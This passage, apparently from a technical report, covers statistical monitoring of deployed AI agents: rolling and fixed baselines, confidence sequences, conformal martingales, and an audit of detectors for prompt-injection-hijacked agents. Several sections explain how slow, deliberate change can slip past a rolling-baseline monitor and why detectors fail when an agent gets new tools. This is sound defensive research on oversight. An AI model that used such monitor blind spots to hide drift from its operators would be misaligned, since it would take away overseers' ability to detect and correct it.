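The rolling baseline absorbs ordinary learning for the same reason that it absorbs a lasting fault. Helm and colleagues prove that if every score from some moment on is shifted by the same amount, the alarm rate returns to its ordinary value once the window contains only scores from after the shift.

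An alarm depends only on how far the current score is from the window's mean, measured in the window's standard deviations. Suppose the window contains 3, 4 and 5 and the current score is 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is 2 standard deviations away. If a fault adds 10 to every score, the window contains 13, 14 and 15 and the current score is 16, which is still 2 standard deviations away. Because the distance is the same with or without the fault, the monitor raises alarms equally often in both cases.

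With a window of 200, the monitor therefore has at most 200 steps to detect a lasting shift, and detection gets harder during that time. After 100 steps, half of the scores in the window come from after the shift, so the gap between the current scores and the mean has halved. The mixture of old and new scores also widens the limits, as it did when the mail agent's average jumped from 4 calls to 8. If the fault changes the spread of the scores as well as their mean, the alarm rate after 200 steps may settle at a different value from the one before the fault.

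For independent scores on a bell curve, Helm and colleagues also give the ordinary alarm rate. With w cases in the window and a limit of k standard deviations, it is

P( |t| > k · √(w / (w + 1)) ),

where t follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. With k = 3, this is about 0.3% for a window of 200 but 1.9% for a window of 10. Shortening the window makes the monitor forget faults sooner and also raises more false alarms.

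A moving baseline could have absorbed a product change at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the coding agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. From 18 March onwards, a monitor with a two-week rolling baseline would have compared medium effort with medium effort, so the return to high effort would have looked anomalous.

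### A cumulative sum on a rolling baseline

A cumulative sum adds up small deviations, but it can still miss the gradual change that the Shewhart rule misses if the monitor measures each deviation from a rolling mean. The sum then includes only how far the rolling mean lags behind the current level, rather than the total change. After a single lasting shift, the deviations return to normal within one window, and the allowance k that the formula subtracts from each case then brings the sum back towards zero.

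When the score rises steadily, the result depends on whether the lag is larger than the allowance. In the example, the lag is 0.5 standard deviations and the usual allowance is also 0.5, so the two roughly cancel and the sum no longer tends to fall. With the usual limit of 5, it raises an alarm about every 40 sessions, compared with every 930 in normal operation, so it would catch this decline easily. If the score rose a tenth as fast, the lag would be 0.05 and alarms would come about every 620 sessions. An operator could take a long time to notice the difference from the normal rate, while the score would still reach five standard deviations after 10,000 sessions.

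A cumulative sum on a fixed baseline includes the total change, but it also includes ordinary learning, which causes false alarms. Helm and colleagues suggest running a rolling Shewhart chart and a rolling cumulative sum together, because the two miss somewhat different kinds of slow change.

### What Helm and colleagues prove and what they conjecture

There are proofs of both the absorption lemma and the claim that a well-estimated fixed baseline will nearly always raise an alarm after a legitimate shift much larger than its limit. Helm and colleagues prove that deliberate change can exploit a rolling baseline if it is slow enough, but their proof relies on further assumptions, which they do not derive from how the agents behave.

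They summarise these results as a trade-off in which a rolling baseline accepts legitimate change but misses slow harm, while a fixed baseline catches slow harm but flags legitimate change. The proof covers only the two failures, which are missing slow harm and flagging legitimate change. The successes are less certain, because a sudden legitimate change still causes extra alarms on a rolling baseline until data from after the change fills the window, and a fixed baseline can detect only harm that moves the tracked number.

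Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor of any kind can accept all legitimate change and also detect every adversary. This is plausible for a monitor that sees only the scores, because learning and harm could produce exactly the same series of scores, but less convincing for a monitor with other information. In their simulation, for example, 40 of the 50 questions have answers that never change, so a wrong answer to one of those can't be a sign that the agents are keeping up with changes in the world. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain when a monitor can also read activations or tool calls, but leave this as an open question.

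The proofs assume that scores are independent and identically distributed while nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation, in which agents carry their memories from one step to the next, violates this assumption. The lemma's main idea still holds, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the distances unchanged even if neighbouring scores are correlated. But with correlated scores, the ordinary alarm rate may be far from 0.3%.

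The evidence on how often alarms occur also comes from a simplified system. Helm and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times each with no fault, with one agent's answers going wrong quickly, and with one agent's answers going wrong slowly. The slow change raised fewer alarms than the fast one at every limit they tried. To save money, they replaced the language model in these runs with a simple program that looks up a stored answer and otherwise replies "I don't know". When the program finds a planted wrong answer, it repeats it 80% of the time, about as often as the real model did. The program and the real model also had nearly identical accuracy over time in a comparison, so the substitution seems reasonable for this task. The results are weaker evidence about agents that plan or check what they are told.

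### A fixed baseline beside the rolling one

The simplest remedy is to keep both baselines and read them together:

| Rolling baseline | Fixed baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A large recent change |
| Quiet | Alarm | A slow change, or an old one that the rolling baseline has absorbed |
| Alarm | Quiet | A recent change back towards the original behaviour, or one too small for the fixed limits |
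| Quiet | Quiet | No change, or a change that the score doesn't measure |

In the example of the mail agent's notes, the rolling baseline would not flag the gradual change, while the fixed one would flag half of the sessions by session 600.

*Q-TRACE* (2026) uses this arrangement to detect attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys with faint pulses of light. It compares recent measurements both with those made when the equipment was commissioned and with the 48 measurement windows just before them. The moving comparison does not flag slow, normal drift in the equipment, and the fixed one eventually detects changes too slow for the moving one.

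Legitimate drift builds up in the fixed comparison, so it needs wider limits, which make it less sensitive. The moving comparison is noisier because its reference is also an estimate. If M recent windows are compared with the R before them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + M/R, which is 1.33 for M = 16 and R = 48. Running two monitors also gives two chances of a false alarm. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.3%, an operator would have to raise both limits from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations. Running both takes little extra computing, since a fixed reference never has to be re-estimated. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests for drift in e-commerce data, reports that using a fixed reference substantially reduced the computation required.

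Comparing two rolling baselines of different lengths does not show how far a steady decline has gone. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor at the retailer Target that uses a language model to score the relevance of product recommendations. It checks for sudden changes against a 7-day baseline, and for gradual ones by comparing the average of the last 7 days with that of the last 30. If relevance falls by 0.01 points a day, the two averages are 0.115 points apart after a month and still 0.115 points apart after a year, because the midpoints of the two periods are 11.5 days apart.

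Meta's monitor for wasted computing power has a similar limit. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes separate detectors for sudden and gradual increases. The gradual detector removes seasonal patterns and compares the end of a recent period with its start, or with the start of an earlier period if usage was higher then. During a steady rise, usage is higher at the start of the recent period than at the start of the earlier one, so only the increase within the recent period counts. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a rise that stays under the threshold in each period can continue indefinitely without raising an alert.

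### A limit on total movement

An operator can let the baseline move up to a limit and then require a review. Suppose the limit is 2 standard deviations from the last reviewed value. In the mail agent's case, the rolling mean reaches that limit at about session 500, when the score has risen 2.5 standard deviations from its start. A reviewer then compares old sessions with new ones and decides whether to accept the change.

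Ordinary learning also reaches the limit, so reviewers have to spend time on it too. If each approval resets the count, the baseline can move another 2 standard deviations before the next review, and a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable change.

Drug regulators call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for updates to diagnostic software. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse in either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), and better in at least one. In one simulation, the proposed versions slowly got worse. In another, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version:

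| Each update had to be acceptable compared with | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When each update was compared only with the latest version, sensitivity gradually fell by 7 points. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but was too lenient after a period of improvement, because an update could lose most of the gains and still be better than the first version. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems but was slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% when updates only had to match the latest version.

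The mail agent's operator could apply this by keeping the average error score from every approved baseline and holding a review whenever the current average is too far above the lowest of them. The statistical guarantee wouldn't carry over automatically. Feng and colleagues assumed a constant population of patients, and their method did poorly when the ranking of the versions kept changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that such guarantees require the data distribution to stay the same over the entire period. Feng and colleagues suggest having experts do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

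### Replaying fixed questions

Replaying saved requests helps to explain a sudden change, and doing it every week can also reveal a slow one. If the requests are questions with known answers, a fall in accuracy is evidence that the change is harmful. If the agent has a memory, the operator should test a copy of it, because the original may remember the questions.

Detecting a small decline takes many questions. If accuracy is normally 90%, it takes about 900 independent questions for a fall of 3 percentage points to equal three standard errors. Comparing the answers question by question can reduce this number, but the test will still need many hours of running time if an agent spends an hour on each task.

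Fixed questions also cover only what somebody thought to include. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the length of its replies, after several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. When users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one of them. A fault also may not affect the final score. In a passage about its 2025 faults, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Labelled audits of real sessions can cover what the questions leave out.

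### Recording a cause for each baseline change

Finally, the operator can require a written explanation whenever the baseline moves more than expected by chance. The record would include the date, the size of the movement, the contexts affected, the suspected cause, and who accepted it. In the mail agent's case, the operator would have no release or configuration change to cite in the first entry, which is a good reason to investigate. Keeping these records takes little extra work if the operator already logs changes to models, prompts and tools.

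Matching movements to causes is harder when several changes overlap. The reports about Claude Code came from three separate changes: the lower reasoning effort, a fault that from 26 March repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and the limit on length. Each affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, and together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. As in 2025, Anthropic couldn't at first tell the complaints from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems. A separate record for each context would have had a better chance of distinguishing the three changes. Anthropic has since made it easier to audit changes to its prompts. It also plans to introduce risky changes gradually, with a waiting period to observe their effects, although this delays good changes too.

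A change can be unacceptable even when its cause is known. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort on purpose, told users about it and knew from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse, but concluded a month later that this had been the wrong choice.

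## Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

Finding out why the scores changed doesn't show whether the system has got worse, because either the scores or the error rate can change without the other.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age alone. Suppose a hospital begins to treat more young adults. A monitor that compares new patients with earlier ones will raise an alarm because the ages have changed. But young adults were common in the training data and their risk is easy to predict, so the model makes no more mistakes than before.

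Now suppose the ages stay the same, but a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children. The model gives each child the same prediction it would have given last year, so neither its inputs nor its outputs look unusual. The predictions are now wrong, and people can discover this only by finding out which children became ill.

### Tracking the error rate itself

The alternative is to check a sample of cases against the right answers and monitor the mistakes directly. Each checked case gets a loss, which might be 1 for a wrong or unsafe output and 0 for an acceptable one. The risk is the expected loss, so with these values it is the error rate. An operator can also set the loss by severity, such as 0.2 for a wrong date and 1 for a leaked address.

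Someone has to supply the labels, and the sample has to be random, so that it includes sessions that raised no alarm.

The operator will also want to check the error rate often, but frequent checks make an ordinary confidence bound less reliable. A bound designed to have a 10% chance of being wrong has that chance only if the operator calculates it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated recalculating such a bound after every new observation, up to 1,000. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

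One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks, for example 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on. The tenth check gets only about 0.01%, which makes its bound too loose to be useful. Shrinking the shares more slowly works better, but it still doesn't account for successive checks using mostly the same data.

### Bounds that survive constant checking

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that has a limited chance of ever being wrong. If L_t is the lower bound on the risk R after t labelled cases, then

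P(R ≥ L_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the chance of error that the operator accepts. The operator can look after every case and stop whenever they like.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against the claim that the mail agent's error rate is at most 5%. The gambler starts with $1, and each labelled session multiplies the money by 2.9 if the agent made an error and by 0.9 if it didn't. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20.

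If the error rate is 15%, the natural logarithm of the money grows by about 0.07 per session, and the money reaches $20 after roughly 43 sessions, when the operator can reject the claim. To get a lower bound, the monitor runs a similar bet against every possible error rate. The bound, L_t, is the lowest rate it hasn't yet rejected.

This version assumes a constant error rate. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence, which bounds the running risk (the average risk over all cases so far). That sequence still assumes independent cases, which is doubtful for an agent whose notes from one session affect the next.

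### An alarm with a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds to raise an alarm only when the risk has risen by more than a stated tolerance, ε. Before deployment, the operator labels a sample and calculates an upper bound, U, on the original risk. The monitor then raises an alarm as soon as

L_t > U + ε.

If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the sequence L_t has another 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

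Suppose the mail agent made errors in 50 of 1,000 labelled sessions. The upper bound on its original error rate is about 6.5%, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points puts the limit at 11.5%. If the error rate was 25% from the first monitored session, even the best possible bets would need about 53 labelled sessions to show that it was over the limit. At 15%, they would need about 660. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in risk grows. A rise from 5% to 11% would exceed the tolerance but might never raise an alarm, because the limit allows for uncertainty in the original rate. With a larger original sample, the limit could be set closer to 10%.

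In tests on images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and shifted others sideways or up and down. With the tolerance set at 10%, only shifting the digits consistently raised an alarm, although to a person it arguably looks like the least harmful change. A monitor that scored how strange the images looked could easily have ranked the shifted digits as the least strange.

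A long period of good performance can hide a later decline in the running risk. If the mail agent has 1,000 labelled sessions with an error rate of 5%, and the rate then rises to 15%, the running risk doesn't reach 11.5% for another 1,857 labelled sessions. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a version that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any test does. This stops earlier good results from diluting later errors, but it guarantees only an average run length of at least 1/δ, so guaranteeing an average of 10,000 requires a δ of 0.0001. It also needs more computation as tests accumulate.

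### A few human labels and many machine labels

Labelling hundreds of sessions by hand is slow. A second language model can label them quickly, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels.

At each step, the labelling model judges all the cases, and people judge a random few. The estimated risk is

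η · M_all + H − η · M_few,

where M_all is the error rate according to the labelling model on the cases that people didn't check, H is the error rate according to people on the cases they did check, and M_few is the labelling model's figure for those same checked cases. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine labels.

In an invented example, people check 100 of the mail agent's sessions and find errors in 9. The labelling model marks 14 of those 100 sessions as wrong, including 8 of the 9 with real errors, and marks 12% of another 900 sessions as wrong. With η = 1, the estimate is 12% + 9% − 14% = 7%. The labelling model overcounted by 5 percentage points on the sessions people checked, so the method subtracts 5 points from the model's 12% for the other 900.

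| Weight η | Estimated error rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 9% | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 7% | 2.8 points |

All three estimates are unbiased, so on average they equal the true rate. The middle one is the most precise, because the labelling model is informative but raises too many false flags for full weight. Zhang and colleagues show that the best weight is

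η = Cov(h, m) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(m)),

where h and m are the human and machine losses for a case, and n and N are the numbers of cases with and without human labels. In the example this gives about 0.57. The monitor has to estimate η from earlier steps only, because choosing it from the current data could bias the result. It then puts the estimates into a confidence sequence and applies the same rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

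### The question-answering experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and other subjects. Each step had one question with a known correct answer and 15 without. The labelling model answered the questions too, and any disagreement between the two models counted as an error. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, which a larger model had failed to answer correctly.

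The running risk crossed the permitted limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the known answers raised an alarm at about step 530, while the new method did so at about step 500. The gain depended on the labelling model:

| Labelling model | Average step of alarm, η fixed at 1 | Average step of alarm, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
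| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 and an adjusted weight, the delay after the limit fell from about 250 steps to 170. This saved 80 human labels but required 15 machine labels per step.

In runs without a harmful change, the share that had ever raised a false alarm stayed below the 15% target. This target limits the chance of any false alarm during a deployment, so it is much stricter than a 15% false-alarm rate per case. But the usual setting in these experiments allowed a total chance of 25%, which many operators would find too high. In the simplified case that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the detection delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), so lowering the part of δ that covers live data from 20% to 1% would nearly triple the delay.

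### When the labelling model is poor

The limit on false alarms holds however bad the labelling model is, because the human labels remove its average error at every step. A model that always overcounts by 5 points therefore does no harm. The correction also adjusts if the provider updates the model without notice, as long as people keep labelling random cases from current traffic.

A poor labelling model can slow detection. If the mistakes it reports are unrelated to the real ones, the covariance in the formula is near zero and η falls towards zero, leaving only the human labels. In image tests with an inaccurate labelling model, the version with an adjusted η was about as fast as human labels alone, while a fixed η was sometimes slower. Using any machine labels also loosens the bound slightly, because the combined estimate can fall below 0 or above 1 and the bound has to allow for this wider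 range.

The deployed model can supply the labels itself. Xie warns that a confident model may be poorly calibrated, so its confidence alone is weak evidence. But with human correction, using an image classifier's own confidence triggered the alarm at about step 760 instead of 790. A monitor with no human labels didn't raise an alarm during the main image test, and its guarantee depended on assumptions about its errors that are hard to check.

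### Betting on conformal p-values

In a conformal test martingale, the gambler instead bets that the conformal p-values of new cases will stop being evenly spread between 0 and 1. They are evenly spread when the cases are exchangeable. A bet on small p-values might multiply the gambler's money by 1.5 − p after each case. This factor averages 1 if nothing has changed, but 14 p-values of 0.1 in a row turn $1 into $111. If the alarm is raised at $100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality.

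This method alone doesn't distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such martingales behaved much the same during slow harmful and slow harmless changes, even though their scores used the true labels. The martingales reliably detected only sharp changes, and their values could fall again once the shifted data had become the "new normal", much as a rolling baseline comes to include a fault.

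Prinster and colleagues add weights so that the method can adapt to a mild change in inputs. Each calibration case x gets the weight

w(x) = how common x is now / how common x was before.

Suppose half of 100 calibration requests were short and half were long, but only 20% of current requests are short. Each short calibration request gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each long one gets 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A new long request arrives, and 1 short and 9 long calibration requests score at least as high. Its ordinary p-value is 11/101, or 0.11. Its weighted p-value is (0.4 + 9 × 1.6 + 1.6) / (100 + 1.6) = 0.16, so the request looks less surprising once the monitor allows for the new mix.

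In practice, the monitor estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. It starts doing so when a second martingale, which looks only at inputs, detects a change. The two together suggest a diagnosis:

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | A mild change in inputs, which the weights have corrected |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in inputs too severe for the weights to correct |
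| Quiet | Alarm | The right answers for the same inputs have changed |

The second row is less certain than it looks in the table, since the inputs and the right answers may both have changed. An alarm shows only that the errors no longer fit the weighted baseline. It doesn't prove harm, because a model that had become more accurate could also trigger it.

### What the weighted method assumes and how fast it is

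The limit on false alarms depends on three assumptions:

- The right answers for a given input stay the same.
- The weights are correct. This is impossible for a kind of request that the calibration set doesn't contain.
- Each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues call this "bag sufficiency" and added it in a later version of the paper, after finding that their original theorem was wrong without it.

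An alarm may mean that any of these has failed. Independent cases satisfy the third automatically, so the correction doesn't affect the paper's experiments. An agent with a memory could easily violate the third, because a note saved yesterday may replace one saved last week.

With photographs that became gradually brighter, the weighted martingale ignored the mild changes and raised an alarm at the most severe, while the ordinary one raised an alarm even at the mildest. Prinster and colleagues also compared its speed with the risk tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas when the right answers changed. These are average delays in cases, with the tolerance set to zero:

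| Dataset | Martingale, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Risk test, same limit | Martingale, average run length of 20,000 | Risk test, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale is more than three times as fast under the stricter limit, but it loses most of this advantage on two of the datasets when the operator accepts occasional false alarms. The martingale also needs the right answer for every case it tests. None of these experiments involved a language model, and Prinster and colleagues leave agents to future work. For now, a risk test with some machine labels seems the better choice for an agent, because its alarm is directly about the error rate.

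### Checks after an alarm

Suppose the mail agent's average rises from 4 tool calls a session to 6 soon after a release. The operator can start by replaying saved requests on the new version, and can also run the old version on recent requests. Both tests need a copy of the system that can't send real email, and each version must run with its own prompts and tools.

| New version on old requests | Old version on new requests | What this shows |
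|---|---|---|
| 6 calls | 4 calls | The new version caused the rise |
| 4 calls | 6 calls | The new requests caused it |
| 5 calls | 5 calls | Each caused about half |
| 4 calls | 4 calls | The new version behaves differently only on the new requests, or the cause is something the copy lacks, such as a slow mail server |

The operator can distinguish between the two explanations in the last row by running the new version on the new requests in the same copy. If it makes 6 calls there too, the combination of the new version and the new requests is responsible. If it makes 4, the operator should look at the live tools and the agent's memory.

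The next check is to compare old and new sessions within each context. Suppose simple requests take 3 calls and complex ones take 9. If the share of complex requests rises from one in six to one in two, the overall average rises from 4 to 6, although the average within each group has not changed. If only one customer's sessions have changed, the operator can look for a cause there and leave the other customers' baselines unchanged.

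Detecting drift doesn't show whether the agent is making more mistakes, so people then label a random sample of requests from the affected contexts. It's best to run the old and new versions of the agent on the same recent requests. If the old version gets 10 of 200 wrong, the new one gets 24 wrong, and 6 of those errors are on the same requests, then 18 requests fail only with the new version and 4 only with the old. The difference of 14 is about three standard errors (14 / √22), which is strong evidence that the new version is worse.

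Reviewers have to grade against current answers. If the company changed its refund policy last month and the agent still quotes the old one, both versions of the agent will look correct against last year's answer key but fail against the current policy, on old requests as well as new ones. The fix is to update the agent's documents.

If the new version makes more errors than the tolerance allows and the old one doesn't, the operator should roll back, at least for the affected tasks. If both versions fail on the new requests, rolling back won't help, and the operator may have to suspend those tasks until somebody fixes the problem. If the error rate is within the tolerance in every affected context, the operator can accept a new baseline for those contexts.

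A small sample can't rule out rare, severe harm. Finding no leaked addresses in 200 sessions is compatible with a leak rate of 1.5%, so an operator worried about leaks needs a direct check on every session. After accepting a new baseline for the scores, the operator should keep measuring the error rate against its original level to prevent bio-creep, in which small declines, each accepted in turn, add up to a large one.

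## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector needs its own test, since an agent's error rate only shows how well the agent works. AUROC, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate don't determine what share of alarms will be true, because that also depends on how rare anomalies are. Many published tests contain far more anomalies than an operator will encounter in practice, and use only tools the detector has already seen.

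### Precision from prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, S the sensitivity and F the false-alarm rate. Among N sessions, πN are anomalous and the detector flags a share S of them, which gives πSN true alarms. The other (1 − π)N sessions are normal and it flags a share F of them, which gives (1 − π)FN false alarms. N cancels, so

precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F).

Suppose 2% of sessions are attacks, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 sessions, it flags 16 of the 20 attacks and 196 of the 980 normal sessions. The precision is 16/212, or about 0.075, so roughly 12 out of 13 alarms are false.

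For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate must fall to F = πS / (1 − π) = 0.016 / 0.98, or about 1.6%. Improving the sensitivity helps much less. If the detector caught every attack but still flagged 20% of normal sessions, its precision would be only 0.093.

The table gives the precision at a sensitivity of 80%:

| False-alarm rate | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 50% |
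|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.004 | 0.075 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 1.6% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

On a test set that is half attacks, even the detector in the top row looks good.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most intrusion detectors based on machine learning still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100.

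Some recent tests of agent monitors report precision at a stated prevalence. In *StepShield* (2026), where 8.1% of test sessions involved a rogue agent, a language model acting as judge had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, giving a precision of about 0.60. A guard based on fixed patterns had a sensitivity of 86% but also flagged 78% of normal sessions, so its precision was 0.089, barely better than flagging sessions at random. If only 2% of sessions were rogue, the judge's precision would fall to about 0.26.

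*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misconduct from the early part of a session, assumes a prevalence of 8%. It requires a sensitivity of at least 75% and a precision of at least 70%, and none of the models achieved both. At that prevalence, a monitor with a sensitivity of exactly 75% would need a false-alarm rate of 2.8% or less to meet the precision requirement.

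### An audit of eleven evaluations

A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in, for example, an email or a web page. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacking or other anomalies in agents' records. In the test sets with both normal and anomalous cases, 16% to 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies. None of the evaluations varied this share, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. Six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

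The researchers then ran the missing tests themselves. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. These were the main detectors:

- The behaviour detector uses ten measurements, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs, but no tool names.
- The combined detector adds a count of how often the session calls each known tool.
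- The sequence detector is a small recurrent network that reads the tool names in order, along with the same ten measurements.
- The text detector uses the words and two-word phrases in every step, including the planted instructions.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training on agent sessions. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but not what the tools returned, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

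Each trained detector had a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data, while AlignmentCheck used its own rule. These are the results on new sessions with familiar tools, with precision and alerts calculated for a prevalence of 2%:

| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
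| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the combined detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. The text detector looks nearly perfect for reasons that have little to do with hijacking.

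Precision also depends on how many normal sessions resemble attacks. The test included "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The combined detector flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the normal sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The table's figure of 0.076 assumes that 27% of normal sessions are hard negatives, as in the test set. An operator's share may be quite different.

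### When the agent gets new tools

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool also found in the harmless training sessions. To lower coverage without changing anything else, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools during the test.

With full coverage, the combined detector had a higher AUROC than the behaviour detector, at 0.879 compared with 0.830. With 78% coverage it was still ahead, at 0.853. At 48% the two were about equal, and with no familiar tools the combined detector had fallen to 0.787. The sequence detector lost its lead over the combined one in the same range and ended up last:

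| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False alarms, all tools familiar | False alarms, no tools familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence, trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

An operator who chose the sequence detector because it did best on familiar tools would have the worst of the four once every tool was new. Its advantage over the other two ordinary detectors disappeared when about half of the tools were new.

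### Why unfamiliar tools look like attacks

In an invented example, normal mail sessions call a search tool twice on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The combined detector has learned to treat frequent searching as a sign of normal work, so it adds 0.5 to the attack score for each standard deviation below the average. The company then replaces the search tool with a better one. The detector doesn't recognise calls to the new tool, so it counts no searches, which is 2 standard deviations below average. It therefore adds 1 to every session's attack score, although the agent is doing the same work.

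In the experiment, this effect added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the score of every session in which all the tools were new. That multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by 5 to 7, so false alarms become much more common.

AUROC fell because the combined detector had learned how much weight to give behaviour when it also had the tool counts. Without useful counts, those weights ranked sessions worse than the weights of a detector trained on behaviour alone. A constant shift in the scores can't explain the fall, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

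The sequence detector represented each tool by a list of numbers learned in training, with one extra list for unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the detector was never trained to use the extra list, and it treated harmless sessions with new tools as strongly suspicious.

Dropout fixes much of this by hiding some inputs during training. For the sequence detector, the researchers replaced each tool name with the "unknown" marker 20% of the time, so it learned to work without the name. For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero.

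They also tried a harder test, leaving out of training one of the five kinds of work at a time, along with all its tools. Averaged over the five, dropout raised the sequence detector's AUROC from 0.693 to 0.808 and the combined detector's from 0.798 to 0.834. The behaviour detector averaged 0.840, so dropout mostly kept the tool names from making detection worse, but couldn't make unknown names informative.

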